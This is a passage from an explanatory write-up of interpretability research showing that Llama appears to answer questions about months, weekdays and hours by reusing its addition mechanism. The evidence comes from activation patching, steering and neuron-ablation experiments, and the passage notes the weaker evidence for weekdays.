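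To tell them apart, the researchers copied the learned subspaces from questions about months into ordinary sums such as "5+9=". Llama never answered with a month, as it might have if the subspace held one. In over 60% of cases it gave the sum predicted by addition, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches. Month questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" made Llama answer "February" to a question about months. Such swaps worked in at least 40% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as Llama normally answers correctly.

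The numbers also had the structure of ordinary arithmetic. Directions fitted on sums, each repeating every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, could steer the answers about months, though only at ten times their normal strength. Setting the 28 neurons that do the adding to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in their block left it at 86%.

The evidence is less clear for weekdays. Sums match the days only if Monday counts as 5. The researchers adopted that numbering after seeing the results, and they used a different one in their steering experiment. They don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days.

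On questions about months, the new algorithm also explains errors that the three-variable model can't. Llama is always right when the sum is at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum is larger and has to wrap round to January. Moving round a circle wouldn't produce this difference. In 63% of swaps from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the output was the correct sum. For "twenty months after October", for example, Llama can compute 30 and then fail to turn it into June.
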